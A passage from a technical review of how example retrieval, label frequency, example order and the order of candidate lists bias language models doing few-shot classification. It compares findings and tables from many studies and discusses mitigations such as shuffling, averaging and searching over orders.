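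An obvious remedy is to retrieve examples from each category separately. With two manifesto examples per category, 98 in total, Mistral's weighted F1 was 0.513, compared with 0.551 with the 8 nearest examples overall. Covering every label therefore lowered accuracy somewhat on typical texts, though a gain on rare labels might not show up in weighted F1. Retrieving labels instead of examples can also leave gaps. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), a shortlist of 32 labels contained only 31.2% of the correct labels for a set of legal documents.

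### Comparing the model with a vote

For all this, similar examples usually help. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, reports that they beat random examples at almost every prompt size, and by more when there were more than two categories. The political texts show large gains as well, but a plain vote over the same examples captures much of the improvement. The scores below are weighted F1 on test data:

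| Texts and model | Definitions only | Vote | Definitions and examples | Share of the gain that the vote recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.515 | 0.551 | 75% |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.570 | 35% |
| Violence, Mistral-7B | 0.548 | 0.760 | 0.774 | 93% |
| Violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 55% |

The abstract of *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* reports the share as 74% to 93%, but that range is for Mistral only. The same calculation gives much lower shares for the larger model, which scored higher both with and without examples.

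Similar scores don't prove that a model copies, because it could reach the same answers by reading the text. A label swap tests this directly. The researchers exchanged two frequent labels in the demonstrations, such as "protest" and "rally", and left the texts and their order alone. They then took the new texts to which the model had previously given either label and counted how many switched to the other:

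| Model and prompt | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, examples and definitions | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples and definitions | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Within each row only the example labels changed, so they must have caused the switches. With only examples in the prompt, the larger model was at least as easy to redirect as the smaller one. Adding definitions made it much harder to redirect on manifestos and protests, but hardly any harder on reports of violence, where the swapped labels were "assassination" and "terrorism".

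The language model improves most on the neighbours' vote when the neighbours disagree. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where support for the top two labels was closest, the vote was right 28.9% of the time, Mistral 47.6% and Llama 49.2%. When all eight neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, Mistral 83.1% and Llama 89.2%. So in at least a tenth of those cases, Mistral gave a wrong label even though all eight neighbours had the right one.

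Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, found a similar pattern on 19 tabular datasets. They gave four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters the same eight neighbours used in a vote that gave closer examples more weight. The vote averaged 85.50% accuracy, and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%. When four of the eight neighbours had the most common label, three of the models beat the vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points. When five to seven neighbours had that label, all four models did worse than the vote. Language models have less to interpret in rows of numbers than in sentences, so their disadvantage against the vote may be smaller on text.

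In multi-label data, retrieved examples with different labels may mean that several labels apply to the new item. These experiments can't show whether a model would then name all of them, because each item had only one correct answer.

### When the model departs from the nearest example

A manifesto sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru reads: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The correct label, market regulation, appeared once among the eight examples, at rank 4. Mistral answered "economic growth", the label of the nearest example. That label also appeared only once, while equality and civic-mindedness appeared twice each, so Mistral wasn't following the majority. But the sentence opens by mentioning an improving economy, so Mistral could have made the same mistake from the text alone.

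Models also reject correct labels at rank 1. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-style In-Context Learning for Few-shot Hierarchical Text Classification*, studied categories arranged in a tree, such as a research field and its subfields. Their system retrieved the three most similar texts with different labels, and GPT-3.5 chose among those labels one level at a time. They compared it with a program that simply took the nearest text's label. The results on scientific abstracts are in micro-F1, which pools all decisions before scoring them:

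| Stored texts per category | Nearest label | GPT-3.5's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 78.6% |

With few stored texts, the label of the most similar one was often wrong, and GPT-3.5 corrected more errors than it introduced when it chose a different label. With 16 stored texts per category, it introduced more errors than it corrected when it did this. Chen and colleagues show one such case, in which the most similar text had the correct label but the model chose another.

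They also tried allowing repeated labels. With two stored texts per category, one label, often the nearest, then tended to appear twice among the three examples. This gave slightly worse results than using only two examples with different labels. The researchers attribute the difference to bias from the repetition.

### Choosing examples by their labels

Retrieval can also account for which labels a model confuses. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) first had a model classify each text without examples and noted its two most probable labels. They then kept only similar examples with one of those two labels. A stricter version also required that the model had misclassified the example, and the strictest required that it had mistaken one of those two labels for the other.

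On three tasks with closely related categories, this raised macro-F1 by an average of 1.5 points over plain retrieval, and by 2.6 points in the strictest version. The models were two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2. The smaller one did worse with plain retrieval than with no examples, averaging about 45.5% compared with 46.8%.

Copying may explain part of the gain. Under the new selection, 44.2% of the examples had the test text's correct label, compared with 30.9% under plain retrieval, so a model that copied labels would be right more often. But copying can't explain all of the gain, because in prompts with four examples, the strictest version had fewer examples with the correct label than the simplest one but a higher average score.

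If a text has three correct labels, the method could make the model miss at least one, because the examples would show at most two of them. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they removed texts with several labels from their emotion dataset.

Another approach has a second model judge whether each labelled example would help. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* reports that ranking the 20 nearest examples this way and keeping the best 8 raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points in two models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Because the judging model sees both the new text and the example's label, it may favour examples whose label matches its own prediction for that text. The small model would then partly be copying the judging model's answer.

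### Adding more similar examples

More examples give a model more evidence, but also more labels to copy and a longer prompt to process. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, raised the number from 0 to 160 for seven models that classified software requirements. They chose examples that shared distinctive words with each new requirement and took care to represent rare categories. In several models performance rose, peaked and then fell, which they call over-prompting:

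| Model | Two categories | Twelve categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo | Gradual decline after about 5 to 20 examples | No significant drop |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Gradual decline after about 5 to 20 examples | Sharp decline |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Decline from the start | Sharp decline, especially beyond 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levelled off | Clear gain between 120 and 160 |
| Mistral-7B | Continued improvement | Steady weighted F1 |

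The results for Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-V3 show that over-prompting isn't universal, and the GPT models declined on only one of the two tasks. But Mistral's macro-F1 on the twelve categories rose and then fell while its weighted F1 held steady, so performance on rare categories probably got worse again.

These declines aren't clear evidence of copying. Llama-3.2-3B often gave several categories to a requirement that had only one, which is the opposite of missing labels. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to how well they handle long prompts. Each added example is also less similar to the new text than those before it. To isolate copying, an experiment would have to keep the number and similarity of the examples fixed and change only their labels, as the swap of "protest" and "rally" did with ten examples.

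## The order of the examples

Reordering the labeled examples in a prompt can change the model's answer. Four examples have 24 possible orders, and prompt writers often pick one without thinking about it. The best-known effect of order is recency bias, a preference for the labels of the examples nearest the end of the prompt. Nearly all experiments on order, like those on label frequency, use texts with one correct label.

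### Four reviews in 24 orders

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four film-review sentences and tested the smallest of their GPT-3 models on every order of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

Much of this came from the last labels in the prompt. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". With three positive examples and then one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative".

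The second-to-last example also biases the model. When GPT-3 completed facts after four examples, it repeated the answers from the first and second about 8 percentage points too often, the answer from the third 14 points too often, and the answer from the fourth 16 points too often.

The bias term $b_C$ from the simplified model of label bias can be extended to cover order:

$$b_C = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i z_i$$

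Here $z_i$ is +1 if example $i$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and $w_i$ is the weight of its position. With equal weights, only the number of examples per label matters, which is majority-label bias. Under recency bias, later examples have larger weights. For one final negative example to outweigh three positive ones, $w_4$ must be larger than $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, unless the model already leaned toward "Negative".

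In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) studied how the order of the examples affects accuracy. According to the summary in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best orders came close to the top results of the time, while bad ones left accuracy near chance on tasks such as classifying film reviews and news.

### A single contrary example

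Liu found that eight "cat" examples could make a model call every dog a cat, and also tried replacing one of the eight with a correct "dog" example. The replacement raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the new description, but had no effect when it came first. Liu doesn't name the model used for this test.

Liu recommends ending a prompt with a correct example whose label differs from the rest. But the accuracy figure again covers only dogs, so a model that repeated the last label would also score 100%. The test shows that the last example can reverse the bias, but not that it improves classification. The method is also of limited use with a catalogue of 50 labels, because only one of them can come last.

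The pattern that the labels form can also matter. When the labels strictly alternated, starting with "cat" and ending with "dog", Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters showed gaps of 72 to 81 points compared with shuffled labels. If these figures also cover only dogs, the models must have continued the pattern with "cat" instead of repeating "dog". If examples had more weight toward the end of the prompt, we would expect the models to favor "dog".

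### How often the answer equals the last label

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, measures recency with a copy rate, the share of answers equal to the label of the most recent example:

$$\hat{r}(K) = \Pr[\hat{y} = y_K]$$

Here $K$ is the number of examples, $y_K$ the label of the last one and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. The measure is easy to compute because it doesn't require the correct answers. Rostami suggests adding examples only while the copy rate stays below a chosen limit.

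The models in this study classify images, and one of the tasks has four categories. Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, got 94% of these images right with no examples and 43% with one. With one example, it repeated the example's label for 83% of the images. That label was correct for about a quarter of the test images, so the copied label was wrong for about 58% of them, which accounts for nearly all the errors.

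With one example, the last label is also the only label, so we can't tell whether the copy rate of 0.83 comes from recency bias or majority-label bias. With more examples, the copy rate fell to between 0.35 and 0.42. Even a perfect classifier would have a copy rate of about 0.25 here, because the last label is correct for a quarter of the images. The excess over 0.25 suggests some recency bias, but much less than the 0.83 would suggest.

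The baseline would be different for retrieved examples. If a system puts the most similar example last, that example's label is often correct, so even an accurate model will have a high copy rate. The copy rate is therefore most useful when the last label is random, or when an experimenter changes the last example and checks whether the answer changes too.

Rostami also tested four commercial models. Three stayed accurate as the number of examples grew, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. Recency bias alone can't explain this drop, because a model that always copied the last label would be right about 25% of the time.

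### Comparing order with the choice of examples

Changing the examples in a prompt usually changes their order too, so comparing prompts mixes the effects of choice and order. Li and colleagues separated the two by testing ten sets of examples in ten orders each. They sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten rearrangements to every set. The spread of accuracy within one set measures the effect of order, and the spread across sets under the same rearrangement measures the effect of choosing different examples.

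They tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and exam questions. Fourteen were open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and the other was GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. The table gives average standard deviations in percentage points:

| Model | Different order | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
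| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |
| Average over all results | 1.97 | 2.25 |

On average, changing which examples were used had only about 14% more effect than reordering them. For GPT-5 nano, reordering had the larger effect. Larger models were generally more stable, with some exceptions.

These effects are much smaller than the 39-point swing in GPT-3, partly because a standard deviation is always smaller than the gap between the best and worst results. If accuracies followed a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about three standard deviations, or 6 points here. Some cases were also much less stable than the average. On DBPedia, the set of texts on 14 topics, the standard deviation across orders was 8.8 points for the Llama model and 6.1 for GPT-5 nano, but only 0.5 for Gemma-3-27B.

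The grid doesn't separate the two effects completely. The accuracy of example set $i$ in order $j$ can be written as

$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + o_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ the effect of the set and $o_j$ the effect of the order. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is there because an order that works well for one set may work badly for another. This term adds to both columns of the table. If it is large, the columns will look similar even when $s_i$ and $o_j$ differ. The results do show that reordering a given set changes accuracy about as much as replacing its examples.

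### Longer prompts and newer models

Random reordering tends to matter less as the number of examples grows. *Seeing the Unseen* reports this for Mistral-7B, which sorted texts into illicit promotion and harmless content. Across random orders of the same examples, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. When the model had to tell several kinds of illicit promotion apart, the standard deviation stayed between 0.013 and about 0.018 as the number of examples grew.

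A systematic order can still lower accuracy in a long prompt. When the researchers grouped examples by label, accuracy dropped noticeably in prompts with 32 or more examples. A random shuffle of 64 examples almost never produces such a grouping, so even if accuracy varies little across random orders, sorting may still have a large effect. Someone can easily sort the examples by accident, for instance by copying them from a spreadsheet arranged by category.

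In the same experiments, the model flagged more harmless texts when illicit examples came near the end. Putting harmless examples there reduced these false alarms but could make the model miss more illicit texts. This is some of the most direct evidence that order affects recall, though only for texts with one correct label.

Other studies found little effect of order. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) cites *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* for the view that order often matters little in classification. In its own check, the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss, a measure of prediction error. The tasks were text classification or simple numerical prediction, and average loss can stay stable even when predictions shift from one label to another.

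Order also affects models that write out their reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five random orders of up to 128 examples in two models with 14 billion weights each, one of them a reasoning model. Order had little effect on classification when there were many examples. On mathematics problems and questions about detective stories, where each example included a worked solution, the effect grew as examples were added. The order of worked solutions may therefore need more care than the order of plain pairs of text and label, even in a long prompt.

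Most tests of order effects in the strongest recent models vary the order of something other than few-shot examples. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models up to 2,000 unlabelled texts and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. In the main test, 55% of the texts had the majority label. In every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy was at least 40 points higher with the best of seven orders than with the worst. The models generally did best when the majority texts came first, which is the opposite of a recency bias.

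The researchers also read 222 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed texts from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200 texts. The model had to classify these texts, which were unlabeled, so the result doesn't show how the same models respond to reordered examples. Still, given this result, it is unsafe to assume that strong models ignore order or that the end of the prompt always has the most influence.

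Models may differ partly because of their internal components. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found components in small models that lower the score of the most recent label and so counteract recency bias.

### The place of the whole block

The order of examples within a block is separate from the block's position in the prompt. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in the same order and moved them as a block to the start or end of the system prompt, or to the start or end of the user's message. When the block was at the end of the user's message, the examples came after the text that the model had to answer.

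Across ten open models and eight tasks, placing the block of examples at the start of the system prompt usually worked best, and placing it after the question changed the most answers. On news topics, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the answers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Larger models' answers usually changed less. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, a Llama model with 3 billion weights changed over 20% of its answers when the block moved from the user's message to the start of the system prompt, while one with 70 billion changed under 10%.

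No position for the examples was best for every model. On news topics, the smaller Llama model did best with the examples at the start of the system prompt, and the larger one did best with them at the end of it. The size of the effect on accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives the largest swing as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another.

An advantage for early blocks is compatible with recency bias, because the block has a last example wherever it sits in the prompt, and that example's label can still have the most influence. Cobbina and Zhou measured accuracy and whether answers changed, so their results don't show whether moving the block favours particular labels. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that accuracy on reading-comprehension tests also depended on whether the passage came before or after the question and answer options. The difference in accuracy was about as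 large in models trained to follow instructions as in base models.

### Shuffling, averaging and searching for a good order

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the examples again for every new text. This needs no extra model calls and prevents one label from always being last. Each answer still depends on the order used for that text, so shuffling spreads the errors over the labels without necessarily reducing their number. Shuffling once and keeping that order for all texts is less useful, because any bias from that order affects the whole dataset in the same direction.

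Averaging reduces the dependence on any single order. The model answers the same question with $R$ different orders, and the program averages the label probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} P(y \mid C_{\pi_r}, x)$$

where $C_{\pi_r}$ is the set of examples in order $\pi_r$. This takes $R$ times as many model calls. Rotating four examples, so that each is last once, requires four calls instead of the 24 needed for every order. Averaging can't remove majority-label bias, since three positive examples out of four remain three out of four in any order. If the model writes a list of labels, the program can instead keep those that appear in enough of the lists, but a strict threshold would drop correct labels that appear in only a few.

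*Seeing the Unseen* suggests averaging when there are very few examples and concludes that order can safely be ignored when there are a moderate or large number of them. But its results with examples grouped by label are a reason to shuffle the examples in long prompts anyway.

A third option is to try several orders on held-out texts with known labels and keep the best one. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 was enough to find one with over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they tried. But an average order was often nearly as good. On DBPedia, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.4% across orders, against 79.5% with the chosen order and 80.0% with the best. The gain was much larger for the unstable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 32.6% to 63.7%. For Gemma-7B, the chosen order was slightly worse than average.

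About 250 held-out texts were enough, so testing 32 orders takes about 8,000 model calls, compared with 128,000 for the full search of 128 orders on 1,000 texts. The search may also have to be repeated for each task. When Li and colleagues used the best order for one set of mathematics problems on another set, it did no better than an average order.

Testing every order soon becomes impossible. Eight examples have 40,320 orders, and 16 have about 21 trillion. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, therefore search in rounds. Their program gives each example a score that determines how likely it is to come early, samples some orders and tests them on labelled texts. It then adjusts the scores toward the best fifth of those orders and repeats the process. The table shows average accuracy on five classification tasks, including a comparison with picking the best of an equal number of random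 orders:

| Model and number of examples | Original order | Best random order | Search in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 examples | 71.2% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 examples | 73.4% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 examples | 70.7% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 examples | 73.5% | 77.0% | 78.7% |

With four examples, the more complicated search did little better than random trials. The gains also depended heavily on the task. With 16 examples, Qwen's accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones rose from 76.6% to 85.2%, while its accuracy on film reviews stayed at 91.8%.

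Both searches need labelled texts. Batorski and Swoboda also tested two methods from Lu and colleagues that don't, which rank orders by how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are. These methods changed average accuracy by −1.3 to +1.6 points compared with the original order, so they were less reliable than testing orders on labelled data.

Choosing the order with the highest overall accuracy can also lower recall on rare labels, since common labels count for more in that score. Checking recall for each label requires enough held-out texts with each rare label. Searching for the best order also requires a fixed set of examples. When a retriever selects new examples for every text, orders can't be tested in advance, so shuffling or averaging is more practical.

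## The order of the candidate list

A classification prompt usually lists the permitted labels, and the order of that list can change the answer, just as the order of the examples can. With long lists, the best-known effect is primacy bias, a preference for items that come early. On exam questions with four or five options, different models favor different positions. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions with one correct option, so although it shows that list order shifts a model's preferences, it doesn't show that list order makes the model miss additional correct labels.

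### Place, letter and meaning

In a list that begins "A. noise, B. food and drink", three things besides the text being labeled could bias a model toward the first option: its position, the letter A, and the word "noise". *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that moved the correct answer from A through to D and found that some models were biased against D. Because D was also the last option, the experiment couldn't separate a bias against the letter from a bias against the position.

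Swapping noise and cleanliness in the hotel list separates a preference for the word from the other two. Swapping only their letters, with the labels left in place, then separates the letter from the place. A model with just one of the preferences would answer as follows:

| Prompt | Prefers first place | Prefers the letter A | Prefers the word "noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual list | noise | noise | noise |
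| Labels swapped, letters in order | cleanliness | cleanliness | noise |
| Labels in place, letters swapped | noise | cleanliness | noise |

In the simplified model of label bias, these preferences add to the evidence from the text. If label $y$ stands in place $i$ and has the letter $d$, its score is

$$u(y, i, d) = s(x, y) + w_y + a_i + t_d$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the evidence from the text, $w_y$ the preference for the word, $a_i$ for the place and $t_d$ for the letter. When the letters are in their usual order, place $i$ always has the $i$-th letter, so moving the labels around reveals only the sum of $a_i$ and $t_d$.

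Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, pulled that sum apart. They tested 20 models, mostly without examples in the prompt. For each letter, they computed the share of questions with that correct answer which the model got right, and used the standard deviation of these shares to measure the imbalance. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, were:

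| Options | Imbalance (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters, which breaks the link between letter and position, hardly changed the imbalance. Removing the letters nearly eliminated it, so this model was mainly biased toward certain letters. Most of the other models also became more balanced without letters, but llama-30B and falcon-40B remained clearly biased toward certain positions. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that their letter and position biases had partly cancelled out.

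Many prompts for text classification list label names without letters, so letter bias can't affect them. But removing letters lowered accuracy in most of the open models, which then had to compare the probabilities of whole answers.

### Shuffled lists of labels

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, tested lists closer in length to a real catalogue. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo each text twice, with no examples in the prompt and the labels in a different random order each time, and counted how often its answer changed.

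| Texts | Labels | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between people, places and organisations (TACRED) | 42 | 87.9% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 28 | 69.3% |
| Questions to a bank (Banking77) | 77 | 35.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 34.1% |
| Requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE) | 60 | 32.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to difficulty, arguing that the order has more influence when the model can infer little from the text. List length doesn't explain the differences, since the bank questions had the most labels and one of the lowest rates.

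A program that always picked the first of 42 labels would change its answer 97.6% of the time when the list was reshuffled, because a different label would usually come first. A program that guessed at random would change its answer just as often, so the rate of changed answers doesn't show a preference for early labels. The evidence for that preference is the position of the chosen labels, which leaned toward the start of the list on every dataset where Wang and colleagues plotted it.

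Their prompts numbered the labels, as in "Label 1: change pin", so a preference for low numbers would look the same as a preference for labels early in the list. They also compared ChatGPT with BERT, an older kind of model that they had trained on each task. BERT's answers never changed when the labels were reordered, but we can learn little from this comparison because a classifier of this kind doesn't read a list of labels.

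Some GoEmotions comments have several correct emotions. For those comments, reordering the list may make the model switch from one correct label to another and leave out the first. Wang and colleagues didn't separate such switches from errors.

### The favored place varies

If a model prefers a certain place or letter, its accuracy should rise when all the correct answers are there. Zheng and colleagues moved them to each place in turn:

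| Model, without examples | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |

The three models scored highest when the correct answers were all at A, C and D respectively. Swings this large are a reason for caution about accuracy scores in general, since llama-30B beats GPT-3.5-turbo if every correct answer is A and loses by almost 20 points if every correct answer is D.

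A small calculation shows how much a preference for places can contribute. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks place $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that the correct answer stands there in a share $r_i$ of the questions. Its accuracy is then

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i r_i$$

A model might pick the first of four candidates 40% of the time, the second 30%, the third 20% and the fourth 10%, regardless of which is correct. It would score 40% if the correct answer were always first and 10% if it were always last. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four positions, it would score 25%, however often it picked each position.

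*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates the $p_i$ by asking a model thousands of times to choose between meaningless options. It then puts correct answers most often in the positions the model picks least, with $r_i$ proportional to $1/p_i$. In the example, this would lower the score of a model that guesses purely by position to 19.2%. Random placement already lowers it to 25%, which removes the advantage of preferring some positions, whereas SCOPE penalizes that preference.

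In a preliminary experiment, Jeong and colleagues put all the correct answers in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. They also report that shuffling the options left accuracy at 64.6% and removing the letters left it at 67.1%, but doing both gave 23.8%, slightly below chance. They attribute this drop to a loss of shortcuts, but an error in matching the model's answers to the shuffled options seems at least as likely.

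*RBCorr* (2026) measured how often models gave each answer after a few examples. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models strongly favored option 1, and Llama-3.1-8B never chose option 2. Their answers were more evenly spread on questions with four choices. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were usually less biased.

Even a recent commercial model may lean toward the end of the list. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that used Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, it chose the last option, D, 22 times, when an even spread would be 12 or 13. Chauhan then asked each question with its options in three orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

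The bias was probably smaller than it appears from those 22 answers. After the vote, the system still chose D 20 times but made only 4 errors in total, so D was correct for at least 16 questions. Before the vote, the system therefore chose D at most 6 times too often.

### Newer models, with and without examples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the answer on eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion weights, to GPT-5.2. They ran about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst place, with extended "thinking" modes turned off:

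| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
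| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Five examples widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in the other five. In Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B, as one would expect if the model answered A to most questions. The examples also gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion weights, a sizeable bias that it had hardly shown without them. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar change in llama-30B, which avoided C without examples and favored it with five.

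It is unclear why the examples had this effect. Li and colleagues first suggest that the correct letters in the five examples may have been unevenly distributed, which would make this a case of majority-label bias. In their conclusion, they suggest instead that an even distribution may have made the bias worse. An experiment that varied only the correct letters in the examples would show which explanation is right.

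Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. This is broadly true of the average gap over all four settings, which ranges from 20.7 points for the smallest model to 4.4 for GPT-5.2. But with direct answers and no examples, DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights, had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, so model size is a poor predictor of bias for a particular prompt.

### Reasoning and other languages

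Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and slightly widened it in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the five examples included worked reasoning, seven models had gaps of 5.5 points or less. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose gap was wider than in any of the other three settings.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues had found almost no benefit from step-by-step reasoning. On TACRED, it changed their measure of how unevenly ChatGPT chose among positions in the list only from 57.9% to 57.6%. The newer models may reason better, but the tasks also differ. A model can easily compare four answers in writing, but if it has to reason about 42 relations, it may discuss only the first few.

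Thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did best. Li and colleagues call these models nearly immune to position bias, but tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking mode made V3.2 more even. V4 was already nearly even with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and thinking mode lowered its overall accuracy.

The improvement doesn't always carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, the gaps were:

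| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The tests outside English used only 1,425 questions per language, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The 20.8-point gap for GPT-5.2 in Chinese is far too large to be explained that way. A team that checks its prompt for position bias in English can't assume the result holds for Arabic or Chinese texts.

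Li and colleagues also gave the models 20 long documents, one of which contained the answer. Most models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, but on the exam questions they generally did best when the answer came first. Models may respond to a candidate list with a long definition for every label more as they did to the documents than as they would to a list of short options.

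### Examples whose correct answer never moves

The case closest to a ranked candidate list is a prompt in which the correct answer is in the same position in every example. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested this in *ABCD* with 1,000 questions that had no right answer. Each was a string of random words with four random options, one of which they had arbitrarily marked as correct. A model can only guess, so it should score about 25%, and all 13 open models did when the marked answers were in random positions.

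Nowak and colleagues then put the marked answer in the same place in the test question and all five examples. Some models now scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40% over the four places. Since the text contained no evidence, the models must have picked up the pattern from the examples. The model gpt-oss-20b referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but consistently scored above 50%.

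These models could have learned "choose the first option" or merely "answer A". Nowak and colleagues also varied how the prompt marked the options and what the model had to write, which helps to tell the two rules apart:

| Options marked with | Model writes | Result over the four places |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | The letter | No model averages below 40% |
| Dashes | The letter | Several models still average well above 25% |
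| Letters | The full option | 6 of 13 models average close to 25% |
| Dashes | The full option | 8 of 13 models average 25% |

If the model answers with a letter, all five examples end in the same letter, and the model can succeed by repeating it. This is majority-label bias, as in Liu's prompts with eight "cat" examples. If the model has to write out the option, each example ends in different words, so the examples help only if the model learns the position of the correct option. Most models' accuracy then fell to chance, which suggests that they had mainly been repeating a letter. But Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b stayed well above 25% in every answer position, even when dashes replaced the option letters and the models had to write out the answer, so some models do seem to learn the position.

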